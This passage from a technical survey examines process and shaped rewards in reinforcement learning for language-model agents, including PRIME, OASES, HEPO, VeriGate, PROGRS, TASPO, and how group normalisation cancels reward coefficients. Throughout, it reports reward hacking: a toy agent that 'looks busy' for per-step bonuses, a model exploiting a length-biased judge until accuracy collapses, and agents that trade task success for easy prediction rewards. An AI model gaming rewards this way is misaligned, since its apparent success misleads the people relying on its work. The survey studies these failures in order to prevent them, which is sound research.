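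PRIME can retrain the reward model on every new batch of attempts because the labels are outcomes. Cui and colleagues consider this the key to the method, since a policy can learn to exploit a fixed reward model. They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with 150,000 prompts and four responses to each. PRIME performed 6.9% better than outcome rewards alone and was 2.5 times as sample-efficient. These results support adding the learned score, but they do not show that the gain comes from judging individual tokens. A run that gave the same total score at the last token would help to separate the effect of the score itself from the effect of assigning it token by token.

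### Scoring agents without repeated attempts

Sampling continuations is even harder for an agent that acts in the world. Oh and colleagues point out that an agent cannot undo sending an email or deleting a file to try again from the same point. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) makes the same objection for robots, which cannot return to a chosen state at will.

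The probability ratio can be computed without repeated attempts, and Oh and colleagues show that it still equals an advantage when the environment is unpredictable, because $Q^*$ averages over what might happen next. Suppose chance decides whether the coding agent's tests pass, the reference policy is equally likely to choose either route, and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy then chooses repair about 60% of the time. The log ratios are $\log(0.6/0.5)\approx+0.18$ for repair and $\log(0.4/0.5)\approx-0.22$ for looking busy. They differ by 0.4, which matches the difference in $Q^*$ between the two routes.

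Oh and colleagues call this ratio the *progress advantage*. They use it to score finished attempts, not to train a policy. For each task, an agent made eight attempts, and they used the score to choose one.

| Method of choosing the attempt | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all eight attempts | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| Best competing score | 33.6 | 55.8 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
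| Perfect choice | 45.4 | 67.5 |

The numbers are percentage success rates averaged over four agent benchmarks. The gains came mainly from online shopping and airline customer service. On a benchmark of general tool use, a single attempt with no random sampling did better than the attempt chosen using the score. Oh and colleagues also chose the best way of combining token scores for each task. This favours their method, although they report that one fixed rule still beat the alternatives.

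Whether scores are summed or averaged over tokens matters because the ratios do not average to zero. Under the trained policy, their average is $\beta$ times a measure of distance between the two models, which is never negative. A longer attempt therefore tends to have a higher total even if it is no better. Averaging over tokens removes this effect of length.

The larger uncertainty is whether public models meet the theory's assumptions. The theory requires a policy close to the optimum and the exact reference policy used in training, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they could rarely check either. They also argue that the result covers algorithms without an explicit penalty, because these algorithms limit how far the policy can move. But the limit normally applies to each update relative to the policy that generated the data, so a series of small updates can still move the policy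 far from the reference.

In a controlled test, Oh and colleagues trained their own 3-billion-parameter model and used the score to choose among 128 attempts at each puzzle. On Sokoban, a box-pushing game, using the true reference led to a successful attempt being chosen for every puzzle, but using a related base model as the reference beat random choice by only 4.1 points. On a slippery version of FrozenLake, where moves sometimes go wrong, the choices fell well short of perfect even with the true reference. A good action can still end badly, so an accurate advantage does not always identify the attempt that succeeded.

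### Rewarding a search agent when it can answer better

For a question-answering agent, there is a more direct measure of progress, which is to ask it for an answer after every search. TACO, the image-question system of Feng and colleagues, does this around a tool call. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, apply the idea to agents that search Wikipedia several times before answering. After each search, the model answers the question from what it has found so far, and the trainer scores this answer against the correct one. If $g_t$ is the score after search $t$, that search earns

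$$\alpha(g_t - g_{t-1}).$$

The final answer earns the normal outcome reward. Suppose the score is 0 before the first search, 0.4 after it and 1 after the second. With $\alpha=0.5$, the searches earn 0.2 and 0.3. A search that finds nothing useful earns zero, so the agent cannot collect reward just by searching more.

OASES adds these rewards to the token rewards and sums them forward through GAE. Over an attempt they add up to $\alpha(g_T-g_0)$, where $g_T$ is the score after the last search. The agent's searches affect only $g_T$, which the trainer never subtracts at the end, so OASES doesn't meet the conditions for policy invariance. The added objective is still close to the original one, because it rewards the agent for collecting evidence from which it can answer correctly.

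Zhang and colleagues train the same model to write the trial answers and perform the searches. They reason that a fixed evaluator becomes less reliable as the agent's searches change. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, OASES averaged 50.0 F1, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words, on five question-answering benchmarks. The best competing system averaged 45.9, and TIPS, which rewards changes in the likelihood of the correct answer, averaged 38.8.

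Comparisons within OASES are more informative, because the systems differ in more than their process rewards. Zhang and colleagues removed the process reward, the training on trial answers, or both:

| Process reward | Training on trial answers | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60.6 | 59.7 | 30.7 |
| No | Yes | 58.8 | 58.6 | 27.6 |
| Yes | No | 57.2 | 57.8 | 27.5 |
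| No | No | 58.4 | 58.0 | 28.8 |

The version with neither addition already beats the best competing system on all three benchmarks, so much of OASES's lead comes from the rest of its training setup. The process reward adds 1.1 to 3.1 points when the model also trains on trial answers. The smallest gain is doubtful because Zhang and colleagues report two different scores for the full system on 2WikiMultihopQA, 58.1 and 59.7.

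Without training on trial answers, the process reward lowered the score on all three benchmarks. Replacing the evaluator with GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did not solve the problem. Compared with the version that used neither the process reward nor training on trial answers, the GPT-4o version scored 0.8 points higher on 2WikiMultihopQA but 1.0 lower on HotpotQA and 0.6 lower on MuSiQue.

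## The view that heuristics are acceptable when the outcome keeps control

Most hints a designer can offer come without a proof. Code that compiles, a search that returns a relevant page and a line of algebra that reads well tend to precede success, but measuring how much each one helps takes many extra attempts. People who hold the most permissive view use such hints anyway, but limit how much a hint can affect the policy, so that the outcome reward takes priority when the two conflict.

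Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, argue that policy invariance is the wrong goal. It keeps the best policy the same, whereas a designer who adds a heuristic wants a better policy at the end of a finite training run. On 29 simulated robot tasks, potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone, and training only on the benchmarks' hand-written heuristics beat both. Their conclusion that the invariance guarantee "rarely holds in practice" goes too far, because the theorem does not cover learning speed and they used each heuristic reward directly as the potential, which may be a poor choice. The result is still awkward for the strict view, since the engineers' heuristics contained useful knowledge that the invariant version failed to exploit.

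But a heuristic used without any limit can ruin a policy. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a language-model judge's score of its reasoning quality as the only reward. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps. The model then learned that the judge gave long answers higher scores, and by step 700 accuracy had fallen to 2.4% while the training reward was at its maximum.

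### Constraints on the outcome

The usual way to mix a heuristic with the outcome is to maximise $J + cK$, where $K$ is the expected process return, and to find a good $c$ by trial and error. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, replaced this search with a constraint. Their method, EIPO, concerns video games in which the agent earns a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The agent maximises game reward plus bonus, but only among policies that earn as much game reward as the best policy could:

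$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)+K(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi').$$

To enforce this, the trainer gives the outcome an adjustable extra weight $\alpha \ge 0$, called a multiplier. The agent maximises $(1+\alpha)J+K$, and from time to time the trainer compares it with a reference policy and updates

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \beta\,\big[J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

where $\beta$ is a step size. If the agent does worse than the reference, $\alpha$ rises and the outcome counts for more. If it does better, $\alpha$ falls.

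In the coding example, a flat bonus of 0.2 per step made looking busy worth 1.2 and repair worth 1.0. Suppose the reference always repairs, so its success rate is 0.6. The agent starts with $\alpha=0$ and looks busy, so its success rate is 0.2. With $\beta=0.1$, each update raises $\alpha$ by 0.04. Repair becomes the better route once $0.4(1+\alpha)>0.6$, or $\alpha>0.5$, which takes 13 updates. The agent then matches the reference and $\alpha$ stops rising. The designer did not need to know that the largest safe bonus was 0.133.

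Nobody knows the best achievable $J$ in a real task, so Chen and colleagues train a second policy on game reward alone and use it as the reference. Each policy learns partly from the other's attempts. If the second policy has found no reward, the constraint permits almost any behavior, which is what the agent needs to explore early in training. In a small navigation task, $\alpha$ fell for the first half-million steps while the agent explored, and rose after about a million steps, once it had found the goal.

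Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, comparing methods by the estimated probability that one outscores another. The plain bonus beat training without a bonus with probability 0.49, so on average it didn't help. EIPO beat training without a bonus with probability 0.65, and beat a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule with probability 0.59. With a different kind of bonus, the gains were less consistent, possibly because the starting value of $\alpha$ and the step size no longer suited it.

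Lee and colleagues changed the reference. In robotics, a policy trained on the task reward alone is often so poor that matching it means little. Their method, HEPO, requires the agent to do at least as well on the task as a policy $\pi_K$ trained only on the heuristic:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)+K(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_K).$$

The multiplier works as before. Each policy collects half the attempts and both learn from all of them, so HEPO needs no more data than ordinary training. On the 29 robot tasks, it beat the heuristic-only policy with probability 0.62, while EIPO and a plain sum of the two rewards did not.

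This reference gives much weaker protection when the heuristic is bad. A coding agent trained only on the flat bonus always looks busy and succeeds 20% of the time. Every mixture of the two routes succeeds at least that often, so the constraint excludes nothing, and the policy that maximises $J+K$ still looks busy. HEPO's constraint prevents the agent from doing worse than the heuristic policy, but the heuristic can still lower success below what the outcome reward alone would have achieved.

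Lee and colleagues found that HEPO worked well with bad heuristics. They asked twelve graduate students to write reward functions for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Two got a sign wrong and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. On a scale where 1 is the performance of the benchmark's own reward function, policies trained only on the students' rewards averaged 0.44 and HEPO averaged 0.94. (Both averages leave out the top and bottom quarters of the runs.) But HEPO also uses the task reward, which the heuristic-only policies lack, and the test did not include policies trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. Some of the improvement may therefore come from adding the task reward rather than from HEPO's constraint.

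HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the best policy, and Lee and colleagues expect the memory needed for two policies to discourage its use with large language models. A fixed limit would avoid the second policy. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds multipliers to GRPO. It follows the standard rule that a constraint's multiplier rises while the policy violates the limit and falls while it complies. A designer could use this to require a minimum success rate, but the agent may then succeed no more often than required. If the coding agent has to succeed at least half the time and still earns 0.2 per step, the best policy under the constraint repairs 75% of the time and succeeds exactly 50%.

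### Gating by the verifier

A constraint limits the heuristic's effect on average success, so the heuristic can still mislead the policy on particular prompts. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) selects the training signal separately for each prompt. If a GRPO group contains both correct and incorrect attempts, the trainer uses the ordinary outcome advantage and ignores the PRM. If every attempt fails, the trainer uses the PRM instead. If every attempt succeeds, the trainer makes no update for that prompt, because the policy can already solve it.

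In an all-fail group, each step gets credit for its own PRM score and all later ones. If $r_{ik}$ is the score of step $k$ in attempt $i$, then

$$c_{ij}=\sum_{k\ge j} r_{ik},\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}-\operatorname{mean}(c)}{\operatorname{std}(c)},$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over every step of every attempt in the group.

The gate guarantees that the PRM never overrides the verifier on a prompt where the verifier gives the attempts different rewards. On difficult prompts, however, the PRM still controls most of the updates. In groups of eight, it controls about 6% of them at a success rate of 0.3 but 92% at 0.01. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got zero reward on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH and 82.9% of those in a harder collection. After an epoch of GRPO, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

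Agrawal and colleagues trained this model on MATH and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Their results separate the effect of the gate from the effect of the step-level credit:

| Training signal | Average accuracy, no gate | Average accuracy, with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 24.8 | – |
| Product of PRM scores, one number per attempt | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| PRM scores summed forward from each step | 21.7 | 27.8 |

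Adding a gate moved both PRM signals from worse than the outcome reward alone to better than it. The crude product gained almost 17 points from the gate and ended only about a point behind the finer credit, so deciding when to trust the PRM mattered more than deciding how to distribute its scores.

The headline gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one are averages of relative improvements. The average score rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. Most of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC. Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that also uses only outcomes, averaged 26.6, so the advantage over a good outcome-only method is small.

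Agrawal and colleagues also prove that multiplying every $c_{ij}$ in a group by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the advantages unchanged. They present this as protection against a policy that learns a style the PRM scores highly everywhere. But a style that adds the same amount to every step score changes $c_{ij}$ more for early steps in long attempts, because those steps have more later scores to sum.

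For example, suppose an all-fail group contains a repair attempt with two steps and a busy attempt with five, and the PRM gives every step 0.5. Summing the scores from each step to the end gives 1.0 and 0.5 for the repair attempt, and 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 for the busy one. After normalisation, the first repair step gets −0.41 and the first busy step gets +1.74, so the update favours the longer route even though the PRM scored every step the same. This is the same effect as the flat bonus, but limited to all-fail groups. Agrawal and colleagues found that wrong answers with high PRM scores tended to be longer, and they acknowledge that a biased PRM still affects the updates on all-fail prompts.

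### Centring the scores of wrong attempts

PROGRS, the method in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, lets the PRM contribute to every group but removes the average bonus for wrong attempts. Let $S_i$ be the PRM score of a whole attempt, $R_i$ its outcome reward, and $\mu$ the average PRM score of the wrong attempts in the group. The advantage becomes

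$$A_i^{\text{outcome}}+\lambda\big[S_i-\mu(1-R_i)\big],$$

so a correct attempt keeps its full score.

In one case, the model had to maximise a ratio of expressions in four positive variables. It assumed that all four were equal and answered 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The argument was tidy, and the PRM gave it 0.736. The wrong attempts in that group averaged 0.643, so centring cut the bonus to 0.093.

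The paper describes centring as an unbiased way to reduce variance, on the grounds that the score vectors $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ average to zero. They do so over all attempts, but centring subtracts $\mu$ only from the wrong ones. Rearranging the bracket shows what it does to the update:

$$S_i-\mu(1-R_i)=(S_i+\mu R_i)-\mu.$$

The final $-\mu$ is the same for every attempt in the group, so it works roughly as a baseline. The rest of the reward is the PRM score plus an extra $\mu$ for being correct. Centring therefore changes the expected update by giving the outcome more weight. This extra weight grows as the PRM scores wrong attempts higher, which is a sensible response to an unreliable PRM and a better reason to use the method than variance reduction.

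The experiments fit this reading. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 74.9% on MATH500 with PROGRS and eight attempts per prompt. Without centring, it reached 67.8%, slightly below the 68.4% of an outcome-only method with the same number of attempts. In a comparison with four attempts per prompt, subtracting the average over *all* attempts, which adds no weight to the outcome, gave 63.8%, against 74.1% for PROGRS. The paper doesn't include a run that only increases the weight of the outcome reward, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on the PRM.

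With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS scored highest on MATH500 and two other benchmarks, but on AMC 2023 it scored 57.0%, compared with 66.0% for an outcome-only run. The PRM also still ranks the wrong attempts after centring. When every attempt in a group fails, that ranking alone determines the update, as it does in VeriGate.

### Reweighting the outcome advantage

TASPO, Yang and colleagues' method for dividing an outcome advantage among the turns of an attempt, gives the process signal less influence than any of these. Suppose a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.8 and three turns with weights of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7. The turns receive −1.04, −0.80 and −0.56. The average is still −0.8 and every turn is still penalized, but the turn that the guidance supports most is penalized least.

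These weights are further apart than TASPO's defaults allow. Each turn gets a support score $q_t$ between −1 and 1, with its sign reversed in failed attempts, and the weight is

$$w_t = 1+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,(q_t-\bar q),$$

where $\bar q$ is the attempt's average score. With the default $\epsilon=0.4$, two weights in the same attempt can differ by at most 0.4.

The direction of the gradient can still change, as Yang and colleagues concede, because all the turns share the same network. Suppose that increasing one parameter makes the first turn of a successful attempt more likely, with a gradient of +1, and the second less likely, with a gradient of −0.9. If both turns have an advantage of 1, the parameter moves by an amount proportional to $1-0.9=+0.1$. With weights of 0.8 and 1.2, both advantages are still positive and their mean is still 1, but the sum becomes $0.8-1.08=-0.28$, so the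 parameter moves the other way.

The bound on the weights limits the harm to the average credit for an action. In a two-step attempt, TASPO's defaults keep each weight between 0.8 and 1.2. If repair succeeds 60% of the time and the baseline is 0.4, the worst-case average credit for choosing it is $0.6\times0.6\times0.8-0.4\times0.4\times1.2=+0.096$. This is about half the correct value of 0.20 but has the right sign. If repair succeeded only 45% of the time, its true advantage would be +0.05, but the worst case would be −0.048, which has the wrong sign. Tight bounds therefore preserve the sign of large advantages more reliably than that of small ones.

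Yang and colleagues compared TASPO with GRPO on household tasks in a text-based simulator (ALFWorld), question answering with search (Search-QA) and online shopping (WebShop). Each cell gives GRPO's result first and TASPO's second:

| Model | ALFWorld success | Search-QA exact match | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.1 → 66.5 | 44.3 → 46.7 | 43.0 → 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74.2 → 86.3 | 36.4 → 43.4 | 63.3 → 78.1 |
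| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 → 90.0 | 48.6 → 49.8 | 75.0 → 76.4 |

TASPO did better in all nine comparisons, though some of the margins were small. More than half of the 3-billion-parameter model's gain on Search-QA comes from one of seven datasets, on which GRPO scored far below the untrained model. The paper lists its main results as "pending final-run verification", so these figures are provisional.

The guidance matters as much as the weighting rule. On ALFWorld, general advice about the type of task raised success from 74.2% to only 76.9%, while using a similar successful attempt as guidance raised it to 81.1%. The full method, which checks that the guidance it extracts fits the current attempt, reached 86.3%.

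### Adding credit or multiplying it

An added process term has no such limits unless the designer builds them in. For the same three turns, suppose a process score of −1, 0 or +1 is added to the outcome advantage:

| Guidance on the turn | Weight | Multiplied, $A=-0.8$ | Added, $A=-0.8$ | Multiplied, $A=0$ | Added, $A=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes it | 1.3 | −1.04 | −1.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Neutral | 1.0 | −0.80 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
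| Supports it | 0.7 | −0.56 | +0.2 | 0 | +1 |

When an attempt fails, the added term can change a step's advantage from negative to positive. This helps if the guidance is right, because a good step in a failed attempt should be reinforced, and multiplication can only reduce its penalty. When the outcome advantage is zero, multiplication gives zero, but the added term is as large as before and no outcome signal offsets it.

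Yang and colleagues ran the closest comparison. They added a second training objective to GRPO, which teaches the policy to imitate the predictions it makes when it can see the guidance. On ALFWorld, GRPO alone reached 75.0%, GRPO with the added objective 81.7%, and TASPO 87.9%. Imitation without outcome reward reached 28.1%. The added objective helped, but TASPO's reweighting helped more. The comparison is inexact because an imitation objective differs from a process score added to the advantage.

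Multiplying rewards differs from multiplying advantages. Tan and colleagues multiplied the outcome reward by the judge's score of 0, 0.5 or 1, so that a wrong answer always earned zero. This prevented the collapse that the judge's score had caused on its own, but accuracy on OlympiadBench peaked at 46.7%, barely above the 46.3% reached with outcome rewards alone. They attribute the small gain to normalising the product as a single reward, and their own method normalises the two rewards separately.

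The product can still change which policy is best, because it rewards a correct answer less when the reasoning is poor. If the judge gave every successful repair 0.5 and every successful busy attempt 1, repair would be worth 0.3 and looking busy 0.2, so repair would still be the better policy. If the judge gave successful repairs 0 instead, repair would be worth 0 and looking busy would be the better policy.

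The methods differ again when every attempt in a group succeeds. VeriGate and TASPO do nothing there, while PROGRS and Tan and colleagues' method keep rewarding the reasoning that the PRM or judge prefers. These groups become common as a policy improves. In Tan and colleagues' outcome-only run, the share of attempts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. If a process term were added, the heuristic would be the only influence on most of the data late in training, even with a fixed coefficient. On an easy bug that both routes always fix, a score that favours long attempts would teach the coding agent to make its attempts longer than necessary. The outcome reward would counter that habit only on bugs where the habit causes some attempts to fail.

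## Whether the guarantees survive group-normalised advantages

Designers usually limit the size of process rewards by choosing a small coefficient, capping the bonus so that a success always outscores a failure, or using potential differences, whose sum over an attempt has a fixed bound. These limits apply to the reward before normalisation. GRPO then divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group before it updates the policy, which can cancel the limit.

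### How the coefficient cancels

Suppose all four attempts in a group fail, and their process rewards total 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.022, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If the designer makes the process rewards ten times smaller, the differences from the mean and the standard deviation both shrink tenfold, and the advantages stay the same. For a coefficient $c$ and process totals $P_i$,

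$$A_i=\frac{c\,\big(P_i-\operatorname{mean}(P)\big)}{c\,\operatorname{std}(P)+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is $10^{-6}$, the designer would have to shrink these rewards by a factor of about 22,000 just to halve the advantages.

If instead the first attempt passes and earns 1.02 in total, its advantage is +1.73 and the failures get −0.63, −0.58 and −0.53. Without process rewards, each failure would get −0.58. The outcome reward now accounts for nearly all of the standard deviation, so a smaller coefficient on the process reward does reduce its effect.

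Without division by the group's standard deviation, the advantages in the all-fail group would be −0.03, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.03, while the success in the mixed group would have an advantage of +0.72, 24 times the largest of these. With the division, the success's advantage is only 1.3 times the largest in the all-fail group.

The cancellation can reverse what the agent learns. Suppose the coding agent faces a harder bug. Repair fixes it 2% of the time, and looking busy never does. Each step earns a bonus of 0.001, so repair is worth $0.02+0.002=0.022$ and looking busy is worth 0.005. Repair is therefore the better route even with the bonus. But suppose the agent picks its route by a fair coin flip and GRPO uses groups of four. Only about 4% of groups then contain a success. In 84% of groups, every attempt fails and both routes appear, so looking busy, the longer route, gets the positive advantages.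 Averaged over all possible groups, the push toward looking busy is about 45 times as strong as the push toward repair. A bonus of 0.0001 would give almost the same result.

Groups in which every attempt succeeds have the same problem. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained small models without reference answers. An attempt earned +1 if it agreed with the most common answer in its group and −1 if it did not. Attempts in the majority also gained or lost up to 0.05, depending on how the model's uncertainty varied over the text. This adjustment was too small to rank a minority answer above a majority one. But Gwak and Ritter show that when all the attempts agree, normalisation nearly cancels the adjustment's coefficient, and the adjustment alone produces advantages of normal size. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model did 1.23 percentage points better with the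 adjustment than with random scores, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 2.54, so the content of the adjustment may have mattered little.

### A prediction reward that led to a dark room

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested a reward that seems much safer than a flat bonus. Language-model agents performed household tasks in ALFWorld, the text-based simulator, with four attempts per group and at most 50 steps per attempt. At each step the agent also predicted simple features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program checked the prediction. If $\Phi_t$ is the accuracy of the prediction at step $t$, the step earned

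$$\lambda\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}),$$

with $\lambda=0.1$. These rewards sum to at most 0.1 over an attempt, while completing the task earned 10.

The reward resembles potential-based shaping but doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because $\Phi$ depends on the policy's own predictions and the trainer never subtracts its final value. It can change an attempt's total reward by at most 1% of the reward for success, yet eleven runs that kept it and GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up making perfect predictions, using all 50 steps and completing no tasks. The success rate reached zero after 30 training steps for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 85 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 65 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

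Wang named the result after a puzzle about why an agent that wants to avoid surprise doesn't simply stay in a dark room. In his explanation, early training produces many groups in which every attempt fails, and small differences in the prediction reward become large advantages in those groups. The agent learns to stay where its predictions come true, so it fails more often and produces more of these groups. Once its predictions are always right and its attempts always fail, neither reward varies enough for it to recover. Neither another 120 training steps nor removing the division by the standard deviation revived a collapsed agent.

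When $\lambda$ was 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, the largest advantages were between about 7 and 9, and final success was 1% or less. Normalising a group of four numbers cannot produce advantages this large. They arose because the trainer pooled every step of every attempt, up to 200 values, and scored each step by its own reward. The bound on the attempt's total therefore did not apply to the numbers it normalised.

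These three runs fit the cancellation argument but don't isolate it, because the agents also lost 0.1 for an invalid action. At the smallest $\lambda$, that penalty could have supplied much of the variation, as Wang acknowledges. Changing the normalisation gives clearer evidence. For the 4-billion-parameter model, success over 140 games was as follows, with one number for each run:

| Training setup | Success (%) |
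|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward | 42.9, 40.7, 48.6 |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 0.7, 0.0 |
| Same reward, all-fail groups removed | 40.7 |
| Same reward, normalised separately from the outcome | 27.9, 32.1 |
| Same reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.9 |
| No prediction reward, no division | 57.9 |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still didn't help. Half of these setups were run only once, and all use models from one family, trained with a quarter of the usual budget. Repeated runs of this model that didn't collapse differed by 4 to 17 points, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain, but the gap between runs that collapsed and runs that didn't is much larger.

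The timing of the reward also mattered. When Wang gradually reduced $\lambda$ to zero, the agent began to collapse while $\lambda$ was still about 0.068, and it did not recover. A faster schedule, which removed the reward while success was still rising, ended at about 40% success in the smaller tests run during training, compared with 49.5% for plain GRPO.

With the same reward, training did not collapse under three other estimators: PPO with GAE; RLOO, which subtracts a leave-one-out mean but does not divide by a standard deviation; and REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. It did collapse under GiGPO, which also compares individual steps but divides within the group. These were single runs, but they also suggest that dividing by the group's standard deviation causes the collapse.

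Prediction can also enter training outside the reward, as an extra loss that bypasses the advantage and teaches the model to write the correct prediction. With this loss, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 52.1% to 68.6% of games over three runs. Training on shuffled predictions gave 81.4% and 67.9%, so the gain did not come from the predictions being correct. With the 8-billion-parameter model, success fell to zero in two of three runs on correct predictions. Coefficient cancellation cannot explain those failures, so moving the signal out of the reward avoids that problem but does not prevent collapse.

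Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance. The success rate fell to 23.4% in the training-time tests, but the agent did not collapse completely. Amplified noise slows learning, whereas an amplified reward that the agent can control gives it a goal other than the task.

### Phantom advantages for short wrong answers

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found a similar collapse on mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a length penalty that reached $\lambda$ at 512 characters, so the shortest wrong answers scored higher than the other wrong answers. Yu calls the resulting positive advantages "phantom advantages" because they reflect no difference in correctness.

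Some GRPO trainers discard groups in which every attempt has the same score. Yu compared three versions of this rule. The first discarded nothing, the second looked for identical shaped rewards, and the third looked for identical outcomes. With $\lambda=0.3$, five attempts per question and 40 training steps, accuracy was:

| Groups the trainer ignores | GSM8K, 1.5B, GRPO | GSM8K, 1.5B, no division | MATH, 7B, GRPO | MATH, 7B, no division |
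|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | 0.718 | 0.000 | 0.675 |
| Identical shaped rewards | 0.040 | 0.747 | 0.000 | 0.639 |
| Identical outcomes | 0.754 | 0.738 | 0.647 | 0.665 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at about 0.715 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each number in the first column is the average of four runs, three of which used the same default seed. Each of the other numbers comes from one run.

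The second rule fails because wrong answers usually differ in length, so their shaped rewards differ too. While training was still going well, this rule removed only about 2 of 32 groups per batch, compared with 16 to 24 for the outcome rule. Yu confirmed the problem in an unmodified trainer that replaces discarded groups with new ones. Filtering by shaped reward ended at 0.160 and filtering by accuracy at 0.763, again with one run each. The trainer gave no warning that filtering by shaped reward was the wrong setting.

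The unfiltered runs lowered the shaped reward they were supposed to raise, so this is not ordinary reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises. Before training, the model got about 71.5% of the GSM8K test questions right and lost at most 0.3 per answer, so its shaped reward averaged at least 0.415. After the unfiltered runs, it averaged at most 0.08. The summed reward favours giving up on questions that the model solves less than about 30% of the time, but not on every question. Most of the damage therefore came from estimator bias.

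A lower penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) and a higher one ($\lambda = 0.5$) also led to collapse. At 0.5, the unfiltered model's answers shrank to an average of one token. Two other forms of shaping did no visible harm in single runs. Rewarding the longest wrong answers left accuracy between 0.736 and 0.754, depending on the filter, and rewarding wrong answers in the correct format left it between 0.736 and 0.769. Yu suggests that shortening an answer removes the solution, while padding or formatting leaves it intact. Forty steps may be too few to reveal a slower effect.

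The danger also depends on how often the model fails. A 7-billion-parameter model already solved 91.3% of the GSM8K test questions, and at most one group in 32 failed completely, so phantom advantages could rarely arise. Designers are more likely to add process rewards to hard tasks, where groups often fail completely.

### What happens to the terminal potential?

Following the invariance theorem exactly doesn't help a learner that compares whole attempts, as Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEV*. The theorem requires deducting the final potential, which gives every attempt the same shaping total. The guarantee survives, but a group in which every attempt fails still provides no signal. If the trainer keeps the final potential, failed attempts can earn different rewards, but the objective changes.

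Hu and colleagues choose to change the objective. They build long computer tasks, such as repairing a company's sales database, from a hidden correct solution. After each turn, a program compares the agent's files with that solution and gives a progress score $\Phi$ between 0 and 1. An attempt earns

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T),$$

where $s_T$ is the final state. On one type of task, all 192 attempts in 24 groups earned zero outcome reward, but the progress scores differed within every group.

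A passing attempt earns a reward of 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, but a policy that passes less often can have the higher average. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and its failures are 95% complete, while another passes 25% of the time and its failures are 0% complete. The first averages $0.125+0.214=0.339$ and the second 0.3125. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the success rates differ by less than 0.2.

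That bound concerns average rewards, so it gives no protection when normalisation cancels the coefficient. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that progress then becomes the whole objective in an all-fail group. They argue that this is safe in their tasks because $\Phi$ measures real progress toward a known solution. They also accepted a task only if 14 attempts to game the score all earned zero. This is good evidence for their signal, but it would not justify using a less accurate one. It is unclear whether the coefficient cancelled in their experiments, because the paper's formula divides by the standard deviation while its training recipe describes only subtracting the mean.

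A 9-billion-parameter model averaged 0.29 on 18 tasks when trained with this reward and 0.25 when trained with the outcome reward alone. Given five attempts per task, it fully solved two tasks with this reward and one without it. Rewarding the level of progress at each turn, instead of the change in progress, also gave an average of 0.29. The experiment is too small to show that potential differences are the better choice.

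Normalising across steps instead of attempts can break the guarantee even when the potential-based reward is correct. The process version of GRPO in DeepSeekMath, for example, normalises step scores across the group before adding each step's score to those of the later steps. Suppose the coding agent's starting potential is 0.4 and a group contains a two-step repair attempt and a five-step busy attempt, both of which fail. With the proper final deduction, each attempt's shaping rewards sum to −0.4. The average over the seven steps is $-0.8/7\approx-0.114$, so subtracting it adds 0.114 to every step. Before division by the standard deviation, the repair attempt totals −0.17 and the busy attempt +0.17.

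The normalisation adds a flat bonus to each step, so the longer route scores higher. A starting potential of zero would avoid this error, because the average shaping reward would then be zero. The original theorem places no such restriction on the starting potential.

### Collapse from process scores alone

Removing the outcome reward increases the risk further. In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using only process scores relative to their mean. Its responses became shorter until they were meaningless strings.

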